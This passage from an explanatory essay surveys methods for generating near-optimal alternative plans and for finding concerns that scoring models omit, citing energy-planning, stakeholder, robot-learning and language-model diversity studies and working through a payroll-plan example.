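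Even a tiny margin sometimes changes the outcome a great deal. Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, construct a problem in which the best plan scores 100 on the modelled objective and 1 on a concern the model omits, while another plan scores 99 and 100. Accepting a 1 per cent loss on the first therefore improves the second a hundredfold. They chose these numbers to make the point, and the trade-off may be much less favourable in practice. They also show that the strict optimum is fragile. After a slight change to the constraints, plans that score anywhere from 1 to 100 on the omitted concern all tie for first place, and the software picks one arbitrarily.

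### Other ways to search the near-optimal set

#### Random directions

Chang and colleagues also developed a random method. It picks some components at random, finds the plan within the cost target that uses them as much as possible, then repeats with a new random choice. They valued it for producing unexpected plans that might give planners new ideas. The searches are independent, so they can run on many computers at once. But nothing steers a search away from plans found by other searches, and the method has no natural stopping point.

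Another method from the same report first generates many plans that meet the targets and then screens out similar ones. This suits a system whose generative model has already produced a pool of plans, because the system only has to remove the plans outside the margin and then repeatedly add to the list the plan least like those already on it.

Crozier (2025) compares search methods in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness*, a study of which lines a power grid should switch on. One method, hop, skip and jump, looks for different plans by minimising the use of components from earlier ones. This normally works because each plan must meet some fixed need, so removing one component means adding another. For example, a payroll plan without supplier 1 still needs software from somewhere else. Grid switching has no fixed total, so the method tends to favour grids with fewer connected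 lines, which operators usually dislike because they leave fewer alternative routes for the power. Crozier therefore also tried rewarding lines that earlier solutions had left off, and found that the choice of search rule drastically affected the number and quality of the solutions found.

#### Mapping the whole set

Some methods try to describe every near-optimal plan. In *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways*, Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters (2025) did this for hydrogen imports from Morocco to Belgium. They compared eight routes, combining four ways of carrying the hydrogen (as hydrogen itself, ammonia, methane or methanol) with transport by ship or pipeline. For each route, they allowed designs that cost up to 10 per cent more than the cheapest.

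1. The algorithm finds the largest and smallest amount of each main component that the margin allows. There are five of these: solar panels, wind turbines, batteries, electrolysers and hydrogen tanks.
2. It wraps a convex hull around the designs it has found.
3. It searches outwards at right angles to each face of that shape, adds any new designs and wraps the shape again, until the volume stops growing.
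4. In the second phase, it draws a large number of designs from inside the shape.

Designs inside the mapped region are valid because a mixture of two designs is also a design. One can build half of each, and in this model the mixture costs no more than the more expensive one. Nobody can install the average of payroll plans A and B, so the mapping suits decisions about quantities better than choices between distinct options. It also works best with few components, because the number of corners grows quickly as components are added. A simple box has 32 corners in five dimensions and more than a million in twenty.

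Near-best designs can differ widely. Kchaou and colleagues found that any one of solar power, wind power and storage can be left out while keeping the cost within 10 per cent of the lowest, provided the rest of the design adapts. A planner who looked only at the cheapest design might have wrongly concluded that a local ban on wind turbines would ruin the project.

#### What every near-best plan has in common

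*Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems* by Dubois and Ernst (2021) replaces the list of plans with a few statements that hold for all of them. For example, to find out how much new transmission capacity Europe needs, one can search the near-optimal set for the plan that adds the least. If that plan adds an amount *c*, then every plan within the margin adds at least *c*. A smaller minimum would also be true but less informative, and a larger one would be false for the plan that the search found. There is therefore exactly one minimum worth reporting for transmission, and the same holds for any other choice of components.

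Dubois and Ernst applied this to a model of the European grid in 2050 with carbon emissions 99 per cent below the 1990 level. The cheapest plan adds 146 terawatt-kilometres of transmission lines (power capacity multiplied by length) to an initial 72. They then calculated how much of this expansion, and of the new storage and generation, was still necessary if a plan could cost up to 20 per cent more.

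Statements of this kind can also show how much a firm would have to give up to satisfy a concern that no score measures. Every payroll plan within 20 per cent of the best total replaces the existing software, but plan D, which is within 35 per cent, keeps it. Keeping the software would therefore mean accepting a total between 20 and 35 per cent worse than the best. A firm that reads this may realise that it cares about keeping the software.

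### Whether different components mean different outcomes

A margin wide enough to admit D helps only if the search then selects D. In the example, D came second because its reversibility depends on a visible component, the existing software. Suppose instead that D differed from A only in a contract clause that lets the firm return to its old system. The search could select D only if the clause were among the components, which would require somebody to have thought of it already. Otherwise, D would look identical to A.

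The method thus relies on a plan's components being related to what people care about, even when its scores are not. This is plausible for large physical components such as power stations, which affect the landscape, local jobs and fuel supply. It is less plausible when the important differences are in the small print or in how people carry out the plan.

Some early evidence for this approach comes from land-use planning. Brill, Chang and Hopkins applied the hop, skip and jump method to a regional planning commission's model and obtained land-use patterns that differed drastically while still meeting the targets. Chang and colleagues report that, in an earlier application to a hypothetical land-use problem, the alternatives also differed on an issue the model had left out. But the researchers chose that issue themselves, so this shows that the method can produce such differences, not that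 it usually produces the ones people want.

Power grids provide a stricter test, because a plan either meets the omitted requirement or does not. Operators must decide quickly which lines to use, and optimising so many yes-or-no choices with the exact physics of alternating current would take too long. They can optimise a linear approximation instead, but sometimes the resulting plan cannot work on the real grid, whatever adjustments the operators make. Crozier searched for near-best alternatives on 13 test networks where this happens, and found at least one that worked for each network.

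This is good evidence that an imperfect model's runners-up can include a plan that succeeds where its top-ranked plan fails. Crozier selected networks on which the usual method fails, so the result doesn't show how often the extra search is needed. A computer could also check each alternative against the physics, so a person did not have to read them. Viens and colleagues similarly suggest ranking the alternatives outside the model, using a simulator or a committee of regulators. They note that if the model and the extra concern are both linear, the best near-optimal plan for that concern can always be found at a corner of the set, so only the corners need ranking. However, there can be an enormous number of corners. A large network made of ten parts with two equally good solutions each may have 1,024 equally good solutions overall.

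### Eleven stakeholders at a German university

*Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent study with real stakeholders, uses people's concerns to guide the search for plans. It examined how Ruhr University Bochum could supply its campus with carbon-free energy in 2045. The university has about 37,600 students and uses roughly as much energy as 12,000 German households.

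They first interviewed 16 people about what mattered to them in the decision. These included university managers, building staff, representatives of students and employees, the state agency that owns the buildings, energy suppliers and a climate initiative. From the interviews they derived eleven attributes that they could measure or ask experts to rate:

- running costs, investment costs and the number of employees needed
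- the primary energy used and the environmental impact of land use
- exposure to changes in energy prices and the diversity of energy sources
- the regulatory and technical burdens of putting the plan into practice
- the campus area taken up and the number of truck deliveries

For almost every attribute, the researchers then sorted technologies in an energy plan into one group that raises it a lot and another that raises it little. Pellet boilers and plants that burn biowaste, for example, are the only technologies that require truck deliveries. The search pushed each group as high and as low as the cost margin allowed. Bergup and colleagues used margins of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent, citing earlier work for the claim that people generally accept up to 30 per cent extra cost. For comparison, they also ran the usual search, which treats each technology separately. Together with the cheapest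 plan, this gave 691 alternatives, some of them identical.

#### Whether the groups helped

The attribute groups produced a considerably wider range of outcomes than the usual search on four attributes: investment costs, employees needed, technical burden and campus area. On the other seven, the usual search already covered nearly the whole range, often because a single technology has a large effect on the attribute. The groups also spread the plans more evenly within the range.

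So the variety that the usual search produces matched what people cared about on most attributes but left gaps on the others. It is hard to judge how much these gaps matter, because an extreme value of an attribute isn't necessarily one that anybody wants. A search that rewards difference can also use the margin on differences that help nobody. With margins above 5 per cent, some plans included equipment that never ran, because building it was the easiest way to increase a group's capacity.

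#### What the rankings showed

In a second round of interviews, twelve people gave eleven sets of preferences, because two of them answered jointly. Each stakeholder weighted the attributes and, for each of the most important ones, described how much an improvement mattered at different levels of that attribute. The researchers presented hypothetical plans to find out whether a strength on one attribute could make up for a weakness on another.

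The stakeholders largely rejected the assumption that the values can simply be added. Bergup and colleagues instead combined them with the CES function, using a baseline parameter *b* of 0.2. With that parameter and equal weights, plan C has a utility of 5, and plans A and B each have 4.8. These stakeholders would therefore often want a compromise that a weighted sum cannot select.

Bergup and colleagues used these preferences to calculate how each stakeholder would rank all 691 alternatives.

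- The cheapest plan came between 50th and 200th for the different stakeholders. Only three of them had it in the best tenth of their rankings.
- No plan was in the best tenth for all eleven.
- Stakeholders with similar rankings did not necessarily have similar roles at the university.
- A deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the university's data centre ran at full capacity in every plan in anyone's best tenth. Across all 691 plans, neither was indispensable.

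The 691 plans on their own left the choice of almost every technology open, but the stakeholders' preferences showed that some choices were uncontroversial and that the disagreement was mainly about heating. One stakeholder gave a high weight to investment costs and ended up with far more biomethane heating than the others. Two who worried about energy prices mostly avoided electric heat pumps that draw heat from the outside air.

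The researchers calculated these ranks, and no stakeholder ranked the plans directly. We don't know whether the stakeholder for whom the cheapest plan came 200th would have rejected it on seeing it. Several plans had almost the same value for each stakeholder, so a large difference in rank may reflect a small difference in satisfaction. The ranks also depend on which plans are in the pool. Many near-copies of one good plan push every plan below them further down, and this pool contained plans from the same searches at five different margins.

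The comparison is also with the cheapest plan, which is chosen without considering most of the eleven attributes. It is strong evidence against using cost alone. But all eleven concerns had scores by the time Bergup and colleagues calculated the rankings, so the study could not test whether a varied list helps people with concerns that nobody has mentioned. One concern was missing from the model: several stakeholders considered technical reliability important, but it wasn't represented. Nobody knows where the most reliable plans rank, or whether the 691 include a particularly reliable one.

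### The cost of a longer list

If the scores record everything the firm cares about, it can get just as much utility from a varied list, because hop, skip and jump starts with the best-scoring plan and the firm can ignore the rest. But reading the other plans takes effort, and the firm may choose a worse one.

In *MGA*, Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990) tested part of this on people. They compared how well people performed when shown either a few different alternatives or a set of similar ones, such as a planner might get by varying a model's assumptions slightly. Their arguments and experimental results support the view that people do better with a few different alternatives, but the experiments are not evidence for showing people hundreds of plans.

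Bergup and colleagues report that in an earlier study of the same campus, by Esser and others, stakeholders found the many generated plans hard to interpret. Kchaou and colleagues had around a million designs, so they used machine learning to summarize them as simple rules about which choices lead to which designs. For example, if wind power is restricted, the near-best designs mostly use solar power and storage and ship or pipe the hydrogen as methanol. If storage is limited, they use wind power with ammonia or methane. These rules are quicker to read than the designs, but they describe only the components, so a person still has to work out what each design would mean for them.

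*Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) reports an experiment in which people were more satisfied when choosing from 12 options than from 4 or 24. They felt overwhelmed or confused more often as the number of options grew. The best number for payroll plans is probably lower than 12, because a plan for replacing a company's software takes longer to understand than most options in an experiment. But the result suggests that a list can be too short as well as too long.

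The gain from variety depends on how the system fills the shortlist. Suppose again that a tenth of 1,000 plans are reversible and that reversibility is unrelated to the scores. A margin of 10 per cent admits 28 plans, of which 2.8 are reversible on average, compared with 0.75 on the Pareto front. If the system picked five of the 28 at random, it would still miss all the reversible ones more often than not. Now suppose that reversible plans keep the existing software. If the system picked the five plans that differ most from each other, it would probably include a reversible one early on, because most of the other plans don't use that software.

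With equal weights, the payroll firm's shortlist of A, D and B has as many plans as the Pareto front of A, B and C. With the earlier 3-point penalty for irreversible plans, the best plan on the shortlist is D, worth 4, while the best on the Pareto front is worth 3. The shortlist leaves out only C from the front, which is worth 2.

The firm gains this only if the list also shows that D keeps the existing software, because savings and speed alone give the firm no reason to consider D seriously.

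## Finding out what the scores leave out

A payroll firm that sees only plans A, B and C can't object to losing D, because it doesn't know D existed. If it picks A and A is better than its old system, everyone involved has reason to think the shortlist worked. The regret ratio won't show the problem either, because it depends only on the scores.

The firm's recorded choices don't reveal the loss. Suppose the system fits a model in which a plan's appeal is its weighted score, plus an amount *r* if the firm can undo it. A common model of choice gives each listed plan a probability proportional to e^(appeal). The firm can't undo A, B or C, so *r* never enters the calculation, and the model fits the record equally well whether *r* is 0 or 100. If every listed plan were reversible, *r* would raise every plan's appeal equally and cancel out. Most fitting methods favour small values when several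 fit equally well, so the system would put *r* near zero. If it then uses the model to train the plan generator or to choose the next shortlist, reversible plans get almost no credit, and the next batch of recorded choices also fails to show how much the firm values reversibility.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) produced this failure in language models. They used PRISM, a dataset of people's questions to chatbots with candidate answers from 21 models. Another model acted as judge and picked whichever answer better matched a target value, such as traditional belief. The researchers then fine-tuned other models to learn this preference. Models trained on the PRISM answers matched the target value better than the originals about as often as chance would predict. Models trained on deliberately varied candidates did so 70 to 90 per cent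 of the time. Because the same judge made the choices and scored the results, the experiment shows what a model can learn from a set of candidates, but not whether people would like what it learned.

### Asking better questions

The simplest remedy is to ask the firm what else matters to it, but the MBA students described earlier wrote down only about half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) had 94 students list what mattered in choosing a poster, showed them 36 possible objectives and asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about half said they had thought too narrowly and over a third said they hadn't thought hard enough.

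To check the first explanation, the researchers sorted the objectives from their earlier studies into four categories. In one study, students had written down an average of 2.6 objectives in their best-covered category and 0.6 in their worst. This gap is weak evidence of narrow thinking, because the researchers ranked each student's categories after counting, so chance alone would produce a gap. If every student had had a 44 per cent chance of remembering each relevant objective, and the four categories had been equally large, the averages would still have been about 2.4 and 0.6.

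Their experiments on improving the lists are better evidence. In the first, 20 doctoral students listed their objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then saw five headings, such as "personal objectives after graduating", and added an average of 4.5 objectives to their original 7.25. They rated the additions almost as important as the originals. But everyone saw the headings, so a second try without them might have helped as much.

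The second experiment tested aids given at the start. It had 158 usable responses from students listing their objectives for choosing an MBA programme. One group had blank lines, another had category headings and a third had four sample objectives. Students given headings listed 12.7 objectives on average, against 9.2 for those given blank lines, but both groups then recognised 7.9 further objectives on a master list. Students given samples recognised 10.8. Bond and colleagues suggest that samples fix people's attention on the topics they mention. Some of the difference could also arise if students didn't count the printed samples as their own.

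In the third experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six requests to extend the list.

| Request | Objectives added, on average | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning that people usually miss more than half, then "add any" | 2.77 | 88% |
| Same warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
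| Same warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Same warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Same warning, with four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Asking students to check their lists barely helped until the researchers told them the lists were probably incomplete. Higher targets produced more objectives, and students rated the additions as just as important as the others. Even with a target of nine, students ended up with only about 11 objectives, whereas students in the first two experiments, who faced other decisions, had ticked 22 and 18 on their master lists. A longer list isn't always more complete, as the category headings had shown.

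Bond and colleagues advise people to list their objectives unaided, then try to double the number, and only then look at any ready-made list. A planning system that follows this advice would ask the firm for its objectives before showing it the attributes the system scores.

Language models can now list criteria for almost any decision. *CritLens* (2026) describes a system that turns a one-sentence aim, such as choosing printers for a remote team, into four to six main criteria with two to four narrower ones under each, for a person to review. The prompts require the narrower criteria to be measurable, which could exclude concerns that are hard to score. The InDecision tool, described in *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (2025), also draws on people's choices. Users first describe the decision and what they are looking for, and later pick among concrete options.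 The tool uses both to suggest up to six criteria that might explain the picks better, and users can then rate, delete or add criteria. Concrete options may remind people of forgotten concerns, but people's picks can't reveal a concern on which all the options are alike.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) reports on another kind of system, a programming assistant that asks users about design decisions. Nine participants said it raised considerations they had not thought of, and one said that without the questions they would have missed at least five decisions. Four found some of the questions irrelevant. Participants' impressions are weaker evidence than the matching against a master list that Bond and colleagues used.

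For *Is That Clear?* (2026), researchers had a language model write 54 questions about six scenarios, such as choosing a smart lock. They kept the 18 they rated most likely to draw out a preference that could change the recommendation. This test is sensible, but a system that applied it after pruning would discard the question the payroll firm most needs. It would not ask whether the firm must be able to undo the plan, because the answer makes no difference to a choice among A, B and C. The study also distinguishes recommendations that go against people's wishes on something the assistant asked about from those that do so on something it didn't ask about. The second kind may be harder to catch, because a firm that has answered careful questions about cost and speed may assume that the system has covered everything.

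### Noticing a poor fit

A system can also look for signs that none of the preferences it can represent explains what a person does. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) did this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, using a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot assumes that people care about some weighted combination of moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. It infers the weights from how people guide the arm by hand.

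In their model, the probability of a movement is proportional to e^(−*β* × cost), where the cost is the weighted sum of the three features. *β* measures how closely the person's movements follow the weights. At zero, all movements are equally likely, and at high values the person nearly always makes the lowest-cost one. Earlier methods fix *β* in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with the weights.

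1. Start with 19 combinations of weights and nine values of *β* from 0.01 to 100, and treat every pairing as equally plausible.
2. Generate 1,500 other movements for comparison.
3. For each pairing, calculate how probable the person's movement was.
4. Multiply the plausibility of each pairing by that probability, and rescale so that the results add up to 1.

If a high *β* is plausible for some weights, those weights explain the movement. If only the lowest values of *β* are plausible, whatever the weights, the person probably cares about something the robot can't represent, and the robot can stop and ask.

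Suppose the payroll firm sees all four plans and picks D. The probability of that pick is 25 per cent at *β* = 0 and at most 5.4 per cent at *β* = 1, reached when the weights are equal. Any positive *β* makes D less likely than 25 per cent, whatever the weights, so the best estimate of *β* is zero. One such pick favours *β* = 0 over *β* = 1 by a factor of 4.6, and three similar picks would favour it by a factor of about 100.

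If the firm picks C, the best estimate is again zero, but the evidence is weaker, with a factor of 1.7. The firm may want C because it judges plans by their worse score, so the calculation can show that the model is wrong but not how. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing objective from a wrong account of how people choose.

The method also needs people to be free to do something unexpected. If the system has pruned D, the firm will pick A or B, and equal weights explain that choice. A person can push a robot arm in any direction, and a firm would need similar freedom, such as being able to edit a plan. Suppose the firm changed plan A to keep the old software running, and lost some savings without gaining any speed. No non-negative weights would explain the change unless the weight on savings were zero, in which case the change would make no difference to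 the score.

For corrections made while the arm is moving, the robot compares the person's push *u* with *u*\*, the gentlest push that would have changed the features by the same amount. It estimates

*β* = *k* / (2*λ*(|*u*|² − |*u*\*|²))

where *k* is the number of dimensions of the push and *λ* is the weight on the person's effort. Someone who pushes mostly sideways to straighten the cup may lower it slightly by accident. A gentler push downwards would have lowered it just as far, so *β* is low and the robot learns little from the correction.

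Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people on four tasks. In two of the tasks, people were correcting a feature that the robot did not represent. On those tasks, the robot ended significantly closer to the desired movement than a robot with a fixed *β*. The other two tasks showed no significant difference. The robot improved by not learning the wrong things from the corrections, since it still had no way to learn the missing feature.

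Some missing concerns go undetected because they correlate with recorded ones. People guided the robot's arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, a concern the robot did not represent. Some of them also kept the cup away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Similarly, if a firm chose payroll plans because they were reversible, and those plans happened to be fast, a system that recorded speed but not reversibility would infer that the firm valued speed. Adding attributes to a model makes missing concerns harder to detect, because some set of weights will explain almost any single choice. Bobu and colleagues expect detection to require many varied examples in such models.

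### Sampling the discards

A more direct check is to draw removed plans at random, describe them in full and ask the firm whether it prefers any of them to its favourite on the shortlist. If the firm would prefer a share *p* of all the removed plans, the probability that it prefers none in a sample of 60 is (1 − *p*)^60. This is 4.6 per cent when *p* is 5 per cent, so if the firm prefers none of the 60, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the share is below about 5 per cent. For other sample sizes with none preferred, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of plans sampled, so a limit of 1 per cent needs about 300.

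Five per cent of the 50,000 discarded plans is still 2,500, and the firm needs only one. If exactly one discarded plan is better than everything on the shortlist, a sample of 60 has about a 1 in 830 chance of including it. The firm would have to read 47,500 plans to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If no plan in the sample beats the shortlist, that is good evidence that pruning doesn't routinely discard plans the firm would prefer, but almost no evidence about whether it discarded a single rare favourite.

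The audit works better when a missing concern affects many plans. Suppose a tenth of 50,000 plans are reversible, and savings and speed are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 10. With equal weights and the earlier 3-point penalty for irreversible plans, the best irreversible plan is worth about 7. The firm would prefer any reversible plan that averages more than 7, and about 1.8 per cent of all plans qualify. A sample of 60 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them. If the system samples only plans within 30 per cent of the best total, about one in ten qualify, and a sample of 29 has a 95 per cent chance of including one. But the smaller sample works only if the designer has guessed the margin well.

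The sample from the whole pool would also contain about six reversible plans, most of them not good enough for the firm to choose. Reading them could still remind the firm that being able to undo a plan matters. So it helps to ask what a sampled plan offers that the shortlist lacks, as well as whether the firm prefers it.

The arithmetic assumes that people recognise a better plan when they read about it. If the firm would notice only half of them, the limit from 60 clean samples rises to about 10 per cent. Sixty payroll plans is also a lot for one firm to read, so a system that serves many firms could instead add one random discard, labelled as such, to each shortlist. If sixty firms each rejected theirs, that would put an upper limit on the rate across such firms, though not for any one of them. Their choices would also give the preference model comparisons that the usual shortlists can't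 provide.

Letting a firm choose "none of these" provides different information. In the choice model, *r* cancels out when the firm compares irreversible plans with each other, but not when it compares them with keeping its old system, which leaves nothing to undo. Frequent rejections of whole lists therefore show that the plans share some fault, but not which one. A firm that prefers A to its old system still won't choose "none of these".

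### When people must choose from the list

Some decision aids don't offer that option. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, studied systems that require an expert to choose from a shortlist of possible answers. The shortlist contains the answer a classifier rates most likely and any others whose estimated likelihood is above a threshold. The restriction can help because experts don't have to judge when to overrule the machine. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study in which physicians and nurses using a tool that suggests possible skin conditions improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

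The restriction causes *counterfactual harm* when someone would have answered correctly alone but answers wrongly with the system. Straitouri and colleagues assume that removing wrong answers never turns a correct choice into a wrong one. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when a person would be right unaided and the correct answer isn't in the set. A designer can count such cases from people's unaided answers before anyone uses the system. The assumption is about what the same person would do in two situations, so no experiment can confirm it. Experiments can check a weaker assumption, but it gives only a lower and an upper limit on the harm, and these are often far apart.

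To keep average harm below a chosen limit, the method takes *n* test cases and finds the smallest answer sets for which

(number of harmed cases + 1) / (*n* + 1)

is no more than the limit. A limit of 1 per cent therefore needs at least 99 test cases, even if none of them shows any harm.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on two collections of answers from people identifying blurred or distorted images, with 16 possible labels for each image. In one, 145 people gave 32,431 answers unaided, and in the other, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers using restricted sets of labels. Every threshold that could remove options caused some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a 1 per cent limit on harm. A designer therefore has to balance the number of people a system helps against the number it misleads. The experiments covered only images, and the definition of harm counts all wrong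 answers as equally bad.

There is no answer key for choosing a payroll plan, so nobody can count harm in this way. But before the firm sees the shortlist, it can write down what it would do without help. If it planned to upgrade its software and the shortlist contains nothing similar, it will notice the omission, and the system can add the upgrade for comparison.

### Plans that nobody generated

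A sample of discards can't include a plan that was never in the pool, and pools written by language models may be less varied than they look. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical answers score 1. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked for a metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers formed two clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

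Answers to the same request will be somewhat alike because they share a subject, so these figures don't show how much variety is missing. The study by Zhang and colleagues provides a better comparison because it also measured people. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four answers to everyday requests, and found that preferences differed widely within every country. The 21 models' answers in English almost all favoured secular values and self-expression, and covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. Sampling the models with more randomness did not reliably broaden the values they expressed.

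Asking for variety worked much better. Zhang and colleagues prompted a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one answer that put economic and physical security first rose from 30 to 53 per cent. Responses from one model with this prompt were substantially better training data for learning different preferences than responses sampled independently from 21 models. The tests used chatbot answers, so they are indirect evidence about payroll plans, but they are a reason not to rely on extra models for variety.

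If a generator keeps the existing software in only one plan in a million, a pool of 50,000 plans has a 95 per cent chance of containing no such plan. Pooling 50,000 plans from each of five such generators only lowers that chance to 78 per cent. If a prompt asked for plans that differ in how much of the current system they keep, and one plan in a hundred then kept the software, a pool of 500 would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one. Somebody has to think of asking for that difference, so the system should collect the firm's objectives before it generates any plans, much as the campus energy researchers used stakeholders' concerns to direct their search.
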